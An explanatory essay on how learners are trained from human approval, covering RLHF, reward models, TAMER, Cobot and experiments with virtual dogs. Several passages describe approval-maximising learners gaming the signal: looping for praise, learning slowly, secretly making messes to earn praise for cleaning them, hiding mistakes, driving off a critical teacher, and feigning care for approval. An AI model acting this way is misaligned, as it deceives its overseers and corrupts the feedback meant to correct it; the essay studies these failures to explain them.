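# Learning from human approval: how a learner should read it, and what goes wrong when it maximises it

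## What an approval signal is, and how a learner is trained on one

Learning from approval means finding out what someone wants by acting and seeing how they react. The learner is whoever acts and then changes its behaviour in response to the reaction, such as a robot, a chatbot or a child. The teacher is the person who reacts, and may be a paid rater or an ordinary user who isn't trying to teach. An approval signal is any observable sign that the teacher likes or dislikes what the learner did, such as a smile, a word of praise, a star rating, or a choice of one answer over another.

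A household robot could be trained with a remote control that has two buttons, "good" and "bad". Its owner presses "good" when it wipes the kitchen table and "bad" when it puts the wet cloth away in the cutlery drawer. The robot has no programmed rules about cloths and drawers, so it has to learn how to behave from a record of what it did, in what circumstances, and which button the owner pressed afterwards.

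Two buttons convey little information, but designers use them because the alternatives often fail. One alternative is to write the goal down in advance. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017), a survey of learners of this kind, points out that a manufacturer who ships one robot to many households cannot know each household's tastes or foresee every room and task. Another alternative is to have the owner demonstrate the job, but people can often judge a job they cannot do themselves. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares such a teacher to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete's performance but still gives useful feedback on it.

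In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert lists the forms of approval signal now in use: a thumbs up or down on a single answer, a choice between two answers side by side, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, an eight-point scale on which the rater has to lean one way, and a pick from several generated images. Some of these rate a single output and others compare outputs. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains language models on the comparisons, reduced to which answer the rater chose and which the rater rejected.

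### Reward, policy and the discounted sum

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learners who improve by trial and error. The learner acts in steps. At each step it finds itself in some situation, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation; the rule may involve chance, so that the robot wipes the table nine times out of ten and sweeps the floor the tenth. Learning consists in changing the policy so that it brings in as much reward as possible over time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the quantity to maximise in the standard way:

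$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(x_t, y_t)\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $y_t$ is the action, $r(x_t, y_t)$ is the reward for taking that action in that situation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now.

The discount factor can change what the robot does. Suppose a designer counts each press of "good" as +1, and the robot has time for only one of two jobs. Wiping the table earns one press immediately, while clearing the dishes earns two presses two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the dishes are worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62, against 1 for the table, so the better policy clears the dishes. With a discount factor of 0.5, the dishes are worth only 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the better policy wipes the table. With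 a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The robot does not know these totals beforehand. It tries actions, keeps updating its estimates of how much reward tends to follow each one, and shifts its policy towards those that score well. It still tries the others now and then.

A policy can earn a high total reward without being one that anyone wants. A misspecified objective is a goal given to a learner that differs from what its designers or teachers want, so that pursuing it well can give bad results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The designer must define the reward in terms of the robot's own sensors, and a simple definition that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but satisfies no one. If the robot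 is rewarded for every second in which its camera registers no crumbs, it can earn a high total by pointing the camera at the wall.

Replacing the camera with the owner's buttons prevents that trick but doesn't solve the general problem. Cederborg describes a teacher who inspects an apartment and judges a cleaning robot by how clean the place looks. If the robot has swept the dust under the rug, an owner who judges this way will press "good", just as they would if the dust were in the bin.

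### From comparisons to behaviour: RLHF

A person also can't judge every action of a learner that needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. To train such learners, Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people judge a small sample of the behaviour, trained a second system to predict those judgements, and used the predictions as the reward for everything else. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits the 2017 work with popularising the method. By 2023, RLHF had become the main way to prepare large language models for release, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The method has three steps.

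Developers begin by collecting comparisons. In the 2017 experiments, on Atari video games and simulated robots, contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and marked which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds. With a language model, the rater reads two answers to the same question. In a real case from Liu and colleagues, someone asked two models whether they knew who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred the second answer. By this stage, developers have usually trained the language models on a large body of text and then on example answers that people wrote.

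Next comes the reward model, a model trained on human judgements to predict how much people would approve of an output. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. Since the raters gave choices and no scores, the developers need a rule that connects the two, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

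$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Say A scores 3 and B scores 2. The difference is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

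In training, the developers know the raters' choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable under the formula. For each pair in the data, the training procedure raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one, with a larger adjustment the further off the prediction was. If the reward model had given the rater's actual choice a 73% chance, the adjustment is proportional to 0.27, and if it had given that choice a 27% chance, the adjustment is proportional to 0.73.

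The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a stand-in built from comparisons. It recommends that developers test the model on comparisons not used in training, and on the behaviour it leads to, before they trust the raw score.

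The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward. The question given to the language model is the situation, its whole answer is the action, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Liu and colleagues note that many versions treat each question as independent of the others. In those versions, the long sum reduces to a single reward and the discount factor has no effect. Developers also usually subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy drifts from the model they started with. They need it because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that strays far enough can find answers that score highly without deserving to.

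Christiano and colleagues needed people to judge less than 1% of the learner's interactions. They used about an hour of human time to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which there was no obvious way to write a reward by hand. While the policy trained, people kept judging its newest behaviour and the reward model kept changing. They report that these fresh comparisons stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model's weak points. Shorter versions of the method, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, adjust the language model on the comparisons without first training a separate reward model.

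### The assumption inside the algorithm

Cederborg argues that converting a teacher's press of "good" into a reward of +1 is an interpretation of the teacher, and that every algorithm that learns from a teacher contains such an interpretation, whether or not its designer wrote it down. An algorithm that maximises "good" presses minus "bad" presses relies on a simple assumption about what people mean when they press the buttons, and that assumption may be false. Imitation also relies on an interpretation that may be false. Someone who eats candy in front of the television may not want the robot to do the same, and certainly does not want it to treat tooth damage as a goal and find more efficient ways to cause it.

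RLHF also relies on an interpretation of the approval signal, and part of it is explicit. Christiano and colleagues added to the Bradley–Terry formula the assumption that the person answers at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, a large enough difference in scores makes choosing the lower-scored option almost impossible. Real raters make mistakes at a steady rate even when the right answer is obvious, and with the adjustment the predicted probability of either choice never exceeds 95%. The adjusted formula is a small teacher model, a set of assumptions about how a teacher's wishes, knowledge and attention produce the approval signal.

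Raters differ from one another, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) questions the assumption that one reward function determines what they all prefer. Lambert doubts that even one person's preferences fit on a single scale, since they drift over time, depend on how the question is framed, and in complicated cases can be circular. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match those preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Casper and colleagues add that the reward model learns from what people approved of, with no separate record of what was in fact good, and that a language model in training can exploit the difference.

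The method's false assumptions do not make it worthless. Cederborg concedes that no model of a real person in a real home will be fully accurate, but holds that some are much closer than others. He measures closeness by the purpose of the system. If the robot exists to do what its owner wants, then one interpretation of the button presses is better than another when it leads to more of what the owner wants.

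That answer depends on distinguishing the goal of doing what the teacher wants from the goal of collecting the teacher's approval. Cederborg offers a way to tell which one a designer has in mind. Suppose an owner presses "good" more often than "bad" while a robot is learning, and stops pressing once it has learned. A robot that deliberately learns slowly will collect more approval than one that learns fast. A designer who is pleased with the slow robot wanted it to collect approval, and it has succeeded. Most designers would call it a failure, even if the code were identical, which means they wanted something else and had misinterpreted the button presses.

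An owner may press a robot's "good" button because the action was sensible, because the result was pleasing, or to cheer the robot up after a failure, and the press looks the same each time. *A social learning formalism for learners* therefore groups button presses with demonstrations, glances and spoken comments as partial and ambiguous information about what the teacher wants.

There are four competing views of what an approval signal is. The first is that approval is a reward, and the learner should act to collect as much of it as possible over time. The second is that approval is a comment on the action just taken, which should make the learner more or less likely to repeat that action in the same situation. The third is that approval is evidence of the teacher's informed preferences, meaning what the teacher would want the learner to do if they knew and understood everything they would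 count as relevant. The fourth is that approval is the standard for each single choice, so the learner should take whichever action the teacher would rate most highly after long consideration.

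## The view that approval is a reward to be maximised

There is a good case for building learners that count a press of "good" as +1 and a press of "bad" as −1, and try to get the highest total they can. W. Bradley Knox's thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), points out that people can train a machine by reward without being able to program it. Machines that learn alone from a pre-programmed score often learn too slowly for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

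The teacher's skill doesn't limit the learner's either. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the trainers also performed the task, and the learner they had trained by approval outperformed them.

Once the signal is a number, designers can also run any existing reinforcement learning algorithm on it, and a learner that looks far ahead (one with a high discount factor) should need less teaching. An owner could press "good" only when the robot reaches the right room, and leave it to find the route, which might be better than any the owner knew. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, count this among the advantages of a high discount factor, and add that such a learner could cope when its usual route is blocked, because the goal has not changed.

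Researchers still propose systems of this kind. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes a plan by David Silver and Richard Sutton that he thinks won't work. User feedback is the top-level goal, and beneath it the system would learn mostly from signals from the environment, so that a little human data supports a lot of autonomous learning.

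### Cobot

One early trial took place in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world founded in 1990, where users talk and act by typing commands. In September 1999, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues placed a program called Cobot in its busiest public room, the Living Room, as they describe in *Cobot* (2001). At first Cobot only responded to others, mainly by answering questions about who socialised with whom. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (2006) that it soon attracted more than twice as many interactions as the next most popular character in the room.

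In May 2000 the researchers let Cobot act on its own initiative. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, or remark on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet"). Four other actions raised sport or politics, two of them by quoting a sentence from the *Boston Globe*. The last two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces, say, that they are tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who agrees joins in.

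Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted some gestures the community already used, such as hugging and spanking, as weaker versions of the same signals. It credited each signal to its latest action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. Knox and Stone learned from Isbell that the discount factor was 0.7, so approval that came three actions later counted about a third as much as immediate approval.

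Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and act on a mixture of the policies for the users in the room. This made learning faster, which mattered because people lose interest in training something that doesn't respond. It also prevented a few enthusiasts from determining how Cobot behaved with everyone else.

Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, or about one event for every twenty actions. Of those users, 218 supplied 20 events or fewer, and for the vast majority the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random. The exceptions were people who had strong preferences and kept giving feedback. "User M" supplied 594 events and liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M chose them 99% of the time. "User S", with only 69 events, preferred remarks about the room, and Cobot's policy for S chose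 those 38% of the time, against 11% by chance. When M came into the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls, and when M left, its choices became more even again.

By the usual measure, though, the experiment was failing. A reinforcement learner that is doing well should collect more reward per step over time, and Cobot collected less. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that people in LambdaMOO prized novelty, so a joke they rewarded in May could irritate them by August. The second is that satisfied users gave less feedback. M and S both gave it less and less often as Cobot came to match their preferences, since neither saw a need to keep praising correct behaviour or to punish occasional mistakes. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was an inadequate measure, and perhaps an inappropriate one, and instead compared what Cobot did with what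 each user had rewarded.

That decision fits poorly with the view that approval is a reward. If Cobot's purpose was to collect approval, it was getting worse at its job with M, and it could obviously have done better by getting things wrong often enough to keep M teaching. Cobot clearly had not learned to do this, and its makers were pleased with the result.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone built a more systematic learner, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It separates working out what the trainer approves of from deciding what to do about it, two tasks that Cobot's algorithm combined.

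People take time to react, so when a signal arrives TAMER has to work out which action it was for. It spreads the signal over the last few actions, weighting each by how likely a human reaction time makes it. In one set of experiments the program assumed that a key press referred to something 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. These shares of credit become training examples, each pairing a situation and an action with an amount of approval. From them TAMER fits a function $\hat{R}_H(s,a)$, its prediction of the signal that this trainer would give for action $a$ in situation $s$. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

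$$a = \arg\max_a \hat{R}_H(s,a)$$

The function is a reward model as in RLHF, except that TAMER trains it on button presses instead of comparisons. TAMER chooses the next action with the highest predicted approval and gives no weight to anything after it, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is close to choosing each action for the approval it would get on reflection, but TAMER predicts the trainer's immediate button press.

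Knox and Stone noticed that everyone else who had trained machines on human reward had also discounted future reward steeply, though nobody had explained why. Designers rarely set the discount factor below 0.9 for a programmed reward, but for human reward they had used 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. The one apparent exception, 0.99, was in a system that took 200 steps a second, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

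### Positive reward cycles

Knox and Stone's explanation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) begins with the fact that people are generous with reward. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, when the learner was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone looked at 46 of their own trainers, who had taught programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, and found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game had given more positive reward than negative.

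With a teacher like this, some loop of actions is likely to earn the learner more approval than disapproval and return it to where it started. A maximiser can repeat this loop, called a positive reward cycle, for ever.

Consider a dog standing at an open door. Its owner wants it inside, and will give +1 when it enters, which ends the exercise. The dog can also wander off for two steps, at −0.5 each, and come back in four steps, for which the relieved owner gives +0.5 each. After six steps it is at the door again with a net gain of 1. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor, one lap is worth

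$$L = -0.5 - 0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + 0.5\gamma^3 + 0.5\gamma^4 + 0.5\gamma^5$$

Each further lap starts six steps later, so it is worth $\gamma^6$ times as much as the one before, and all the laps together are worth $L/(1-\gamma^6)$. Entering is worth 1 whatever the discount factor, because its reward comes immediately.

| Discount factor | One lap | Endless laps | What a maximiser does |
|---|---|---|---|
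| 0.7 | −0.23 | −0.26 | enters |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.95 | enters |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 2.64 | circles for ever |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 16.0 | circles for ever |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | circles for ever |

The behaviour changes at a discount factor of about 0.903, which the owner never sees. With a factor of 0.95, the owner could still get the dog inside by offering more than 2.64 for entering, and with 0.99 by offering about 16. With a factor of 1, no finite reward is enough. The owner could also remove the loop by scolding the dog for leaving as heavily as they praise it for returning, but Knox and Stone suspect that avoiding every such loop would be "severely unnatural" for a trainer. Cederborg cites experiments in which people praised more than they punished over such a loop.

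Knox and Stone looked for the effect in two experiments. In one, they took reward models fitted to 19 people who had trained TAMER on the hill-climbing car. They gave each model to a learner that could plan ahead, and varied only the discount factor. With a factor of 1, all 19 learners ended with the worst possible score, never reaching the top within the 400 steps allowed. With a factor of 0.99, 18 of them reached it. The researchers watched five of the learners with a factor of 1, and each was going round in circles. All 19 collected more predicted approval per attempt with a factor of 1 than with a factor of 0, so they were succeeding at the goal the algorithm had given them.

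The 19 people had been teaching a learner that attended only to the next signal, and might have pressed the keys differently for one that planned ahead. The other experiment avoided this problem by setting each learner's discount factor from the start. Online workers used two keys to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, and each worker's robot had a factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as the factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not.

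Some trainers adapted. Most of those with a factor of 0.99 or 1 punished more than they rewarded, and one with 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models that the trainers produced contained at least one positive reward cycle, including half of the models from people who had mostly punished. The groups had only 7 to 10 people each and the maze was tiny, but the two experiments gave consistent results.

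### The short horizon and what it costs

Knox and Stone's first answer was the short horizon that TAMER already used. For tasks that end at a goal, they recommended a discount factor at or near 0. A dog that cares only about the next signal compares +1 for entering with −0.5 for wandering off, and goes in.

Such a learner finds out which action to take in each situation but never what the actions are for, so the trainer has to do the thinking and micromanage it. The owner who hoped to press "good" just once, when it reached the right room, now has to approve every turn on the way.

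In their later work, Knox and Stone tried to make the learner look ahead again. They suspected that much of the damage arose because reaching the goal ended the supply of approval, so they made the task seem continuous to the learner. When the robot reached the water, it was back at the start with more approval to earn. If the dog's owner likewise lets it out again each time it enters, entering over and over is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 with a discount factor of 0.95, against 2.64 for the loop. Knox and Stone rejected the alternative of making every reward negative, which would make the learner hurry to finish, because a trainer may want the robot to avoid some endings, such as falling down the stairs.

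This worked in the maze. The 0.99 group now had the highest rate of full success, though it was not clearly better than the groups with lower factors. A clearer difference appeared when the researchers took robots that had learned the task and put a wall across the best route, two squares below the water. Of the robots with a factor of 0.99, 9 out of 19 still reached the water, compared with 1 out of 14 with a factor of 0.9 and none with lower factors. Apparently, the 0.99 group had learned something about where the water was, while the others had mostly learned a list of turns.

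The remedy has limits. In a continuing task, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so general generosity does no harm, but being especially generous about the loop still does. The maze was also small enough for the program to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. In bigger worlds, a learner has to concentrate on situations near its current one. When Knox and Stone built a learner that did this, the median number of steps before it first found the water rose from 70 to 250. They think the cause was again the trainers' generosity, which made the places the robot had already visited look better than new ones. They left the problem open.

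### Cederborg's test

Cederborg's thought experiments suggest that a positive reward cycle belongs to a larger family of problems, and so may not be just a technical fault that a better algorithm could remove. One member of this family is the robot that learns slowly so that its owner will keep praising it, and Cederborg describes three others.

A robot could make a mess in secret and then earn praise for cleaning it up. This is a positive reward cycle in which the teacher sees only the cleaning. A robot could also hide a mistake so that the teacher doesn't press "bad".

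In the last case, the teacher criticises more than they praise, and the robot can reduce its losses by being so unpleasant that the teacher gives up. Suppose 100 steps of lessons remain, with an average reward of −0.2 each, for a total of −20. If later steps count in full, the robot does better by committing a single outrage that earns −5 and ends the lessons. It then loses its most informative teacher, since a teacher who objects often gives it a lot of information about what not to do.

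Cederborg judges the slow learner's trick by whether its designer would call it a success, and the same test works for all four. Someone running a contest for the most-praised robot might call them successes, but few people who wanted a clean kitchen would. The test shows that a designer who gives a household robot the goal of maximising approval is relying on the robot not to be very good at it. It doesn't show that a learner will find these tricks. Cobot had little opportunity to, because it had only nine harmless things to do in a chat room.

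A short horizon prevents some of these problems. Learning slowly, making a mess and driving off a critic all involve accepting less approval now for more later, which a learner with a discount factor of 0 won't do. Concealment is harder to prevent, because if sweeping the dust under the rug earns an immediate "good", TAMER's rule favours it.

Punishing the robot when the owner eventually lifts the rug, as a defender of maximising might argue will happen, also rewards hiding the dust better, because the punishment comes only when the owner finds out. Byrnes similarly expects that if a person secretly watches a robot and presses a reward button whenever it follows the rules, the robot will acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with underlying deceit.

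### Byrnes on the human drive for approval

People also learn from approval, and most of them don't behave like that robot. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history. If that is right, we need to explain why most people are not ruthless approval-maximisers.

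Byrnes offers an explanation in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner whose built-in reward function makes pain bad, eating when hungry good, and so on. He calls one component of this function Approval Reward. It makes us feel good when another person seems pleased and bad when they seem displeased. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, but it extends to cases where the other person is absent and we only imagine their reaction. Byrnes thinks this happens to most people thousands of times a day.

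A button press depends on what the teacher sees. On his account, Approval Reward also responds to a person's own thoughts and plans. A child alone in the kitchen who considers blaming the dog for the missing cake can feel ashamed of the idea before doing anything. A trick that depends on the teacher not knowing therefore loses much of its appeal, because the person imagines a teacher who knows. People come to take pride in following a rule even when no one is watching.

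Byrnes also thinks it changes how people pursue distant goals. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor signs up for a chemistry class, and someone who wants a car starts saving. A reinforcement learner would need a discount factor extremely close to 1 for a reward 15 years away to affect its choices. Byrnes argues that people usually feel the reward at once, as pride in the plan and in what their friends would think of it. In that respect people are more like TAMER than like the far-sighted robots in the maze, except that the approval comes from an imagined friend instead of a trainer pressing a button.

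Byrnes also attributes credit-seeking, blame-avoidance and status-seeking to this drive. In the discussion of an earlier post, *Social drives 2* (2025), he describes how it can turn people against each other. In his example, Carol admires Doris, who values something, such as honesty or baggy jeans. Carol gets angry with Ella for lacking it, because the anger shows Doris that Carol is on her side. Byrnes acknowledges that much of this is conjecture. The groups of brain cells his theory requires are hypothetical, and his case rests mainly on how well the theory fits everyday behaviour.

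Byrnes thinks that whether an artificial learner would have such a drive depends on how people build it. Large language models learn largely by imitating people, so they show some of the same behaviour. He takes no side on whether that behaviour would persist in much more powerful models, since he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could work out almost anything for itself. A pure reinforcement learner would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote one in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Almost all the reward functions in the research literature depend on outward behaviour, like the button.

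Writing such a drive into an AGI might not be enough. A reader commenting on the *6 reasons* post suggested that the drive is hard to cheat in humans because people cannot edit their own minds and are not easy to fool, and that perhaps neither is true for an AGI. Byrnes replied that he had strong concerns of the same kind, but no proof that the idea must fail.

He also explains why a perfect maximiser would have no use for the drive. It could gain at least as much by acting as if it cared about approval, only when that was useful, as by actually caring. He suggests that humans do better by wanting approval for its own sake because they often fail to think of the useful strategy or can't be bothered to carry it out. He doesn't expect an AGI to have that weakness.

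## The view that approval comments on the action just taken

When a robot's owner presses "good", they may mean "that was the right thing to do here". On this view, the press is a comment on what the robot has just done, and the robot should use it to work out how its owner wants it to behave. Once it has worked that out, it has no reason to seek more presses.

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people already treat praise as a comment on the action just taken. An animal that walks down a path because there is honey at the end will stop when the honey runs out. But a toddler struggling to open a box carries on until it is open, even if her mother smiles at her efforts and then has to leave. A student whose mentor praised short, clear sentences goes on writing them after the mentor has stopped reading the work. If the smile and the praise were only rewards,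 both learners should have given up when they stopped receiving them. These cases are imagined, though, and a defender of the reward view could reply that an open box is a reward too.

For a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, a learner behaves the same way whether it reads approval as a reward or as a comment on its action. The two readings can lead to different behaviour in a sequence of actions, because a teacher who praises every good step may let a reward-maximising learner repeat a loop of actions that earns net positive reward. Experimenters can therefore infer what teachers mean by their praise from where in a sequence they give it.

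### Sophie's Kitchen

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reported on 18 people who taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the mixture into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The teachers could communicate with Sophie only by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, with the option of clicking on an object to show what the message was about. Sophie was an ordinary reinforcement learner and treated every message as a reward.

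The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 teachers sent positive messages about an empty bowl or tray while it was on the shelf in front of the learner. They were telling her to pick it up, as many said in interviews. They can't have been praising a past action, because no step of the recipe leaves an empty bowl on the shelf.

Like Knox and Stone's trainers, these teachers were generous, and about 70% of their messages were positive. Some teachers believed that Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on criticism because Sophie did not visibly react to it. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, describes a later experiment that gives the first explanation some support. Teachers who had a separate button for encouragement used the ordinary feedback less for that purpose.

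Sophie's teachers also adapted to her. The number of messages they sent per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, as they realised that she was learning from them. The researchers had expected it to fall. Many teachers tried clicking on objects, noticed that it made no difference, and stopped.

These people were clearly trying to communicate with Sophie, which is a reason not to treat their messages as quantities to collect. But a learner that took every message as a comment on its last action would also have misunderstood many of them.

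### Dogs that walk in circles

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues designed a task to separate the two meanings. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a garden of three by three tiles and has to reach the house in the top right corner by going up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are flower beds. After each step, the teacher moves a slider that runs from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

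Suppose the dog goes up twice and right once, then down into the flower bed, down again, and left to where it started. Four of these six steps are correct, including the one out of the flower bed. A teacher who praises each correct step with +0.5 and scolds each wrong one with −0.5 therefore gives the dog a total of +1 for going round in a circle.

In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate steps, each by a different dog. For 36 of the people, the judgements added up to a positive total for the loop, and the average total was +1.20. Only one person gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises approval. Most participants also said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so they could see that the sequence was attractive.

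Most people still showed this habit when they had a single dog to train over time. In the second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog for eight "days". The dog's moves were fixed in advance so that it seemed to learn, and it performed perfectly on days six and seven. On day eight it walked the loop, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a positive total, with an average of +0.67.

Because the average had fallen, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with 41 new people and seven perfect days before the loop. The average was +0.19, not significantly different from zero. People cut back their praise once a dog knows its job, and with enough time this can remove the loop. But the teachers still praised each correct step on the path, and a maximiser would have had many days to exploit the loop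 before it disappeared.

The researchers also checked whether the slider had confused people by mixing physical rewards with words. They gave 40 people a slider with only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 a slider with only scolding and praise. In the first group, 36 people produced at least one loop that they thought a dog would like, as did 35 in the second group.

The strongest evidence comes from three further experiments, with 180 people in each, in which the dogs really learned. Some were maximisers of various designs. Others treated each signal as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind. A dog of this second kind began with a list of possible policies, 2,592 in the simplest version, and after each signal raised the probability of the policies that would explain it:

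$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the policy the teacher wants, and $f_i$ is the teacher's signal after the dog took action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The dog expected praise when its action matched the policy and punishment when it didn't.

After ten days, people had taught both kinds of dog to stay on the path. The dogs that read signals as evidence usually went on into the house. The maximisers tended to stay outside and walk back and forth for praise. Dogs that could plan ahead were better at maximising and harder to train. Simulated teachers who praised the dog only for entering the house, and punished it for stepping into the flower beds or walking backwards, eventually succeeded with every kind of dog, so the task was learnable.

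The human teachers did not change their methods to suit a maximiser. In two of the experiments, they even gave some of the maximisers slightly more praise for steps along the way. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

One group of teachers fits neither view. Ho and colleagues sorted the 39 people in the first 2015 experiment by their pattern of feedback. Seventeen praised correct actions and punished incorrect ones, as the comment view predicts. Another 17 praised the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. (A re-analysis in 2019 put the groups at 15 and 16.) Most of this second group had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they had understood the goal. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first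 lesson, or assuming that the dog could tell paths from flower beds. A dog that took their praise to mean "that was the right step" would have learned to walk away from the house.

### How people read punishment

The experiments with dogs concern what teachers mean, while *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) examines how people understand punishment. People expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message, and in some situations they prefer the harmless one. They look for the message in a punishment, and they expect the punishment to teach more when its message is easier to work out. Some of these results are about what people expect to work, which may differ from what does work, but the results are hard to explain if punishment is only an incentive.

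The message also depends on what the learner believes about the teacher. Ho and colleagues' 2019 paper discusses a series of older studies on praise and criticism. When learners thought the teacher didn't know how able they were, they took praise well and criticism badly. When they thought the teacher did know, the pattern reversed, presumably because praise for an easy task suggests that the teacher expected little. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes similar findings about authorities in imaginary societies. What people concluded from seeing an authority punish someone depended on their prior beliefs about how fair the authority was and how wrong the act was.

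Ho and colleagues think rewards and punishments get their meaning partly from being pleasant or unpleasant, and so aren't arbitrary signs. For example, a teacher could hardly use electric shocks to mean "well done". A full account may therefore need both views.

### Policy shaping

A learner that treats approval as a comment needs some way to allow for teachers' mistakes. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm that uses feedback as labels on actions instead of as reward. The learner keeps a separate count for each action in each situation. Let $d$ be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, and let $C$ be the chance that any one judgement is right. The probability that the action is a good one is then

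$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}$$

The formula starts from even odds. If $C$ is 0.8, an approval is four times as likely after a good action as after a bad one, so each approval multiplies the odds by four. Two approvals make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. One disapproval cancels one approval. If $C$ is 0.5, approval is equally likely after good and bad actions, so the probability stays at 0.5 however often the teacher presses the button.

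Extra approval makes this learner more certain that an action was right, but the learner doesn't try to accumulate approval. A dog at an open door learns that going in is right, wandering off is wrong, and coming back is right if it has wandered off. It has no reason to wander off just to be praised for coming back. Similarly, praise for cleaning the kitchen gives a robot no reason to make a mess first.

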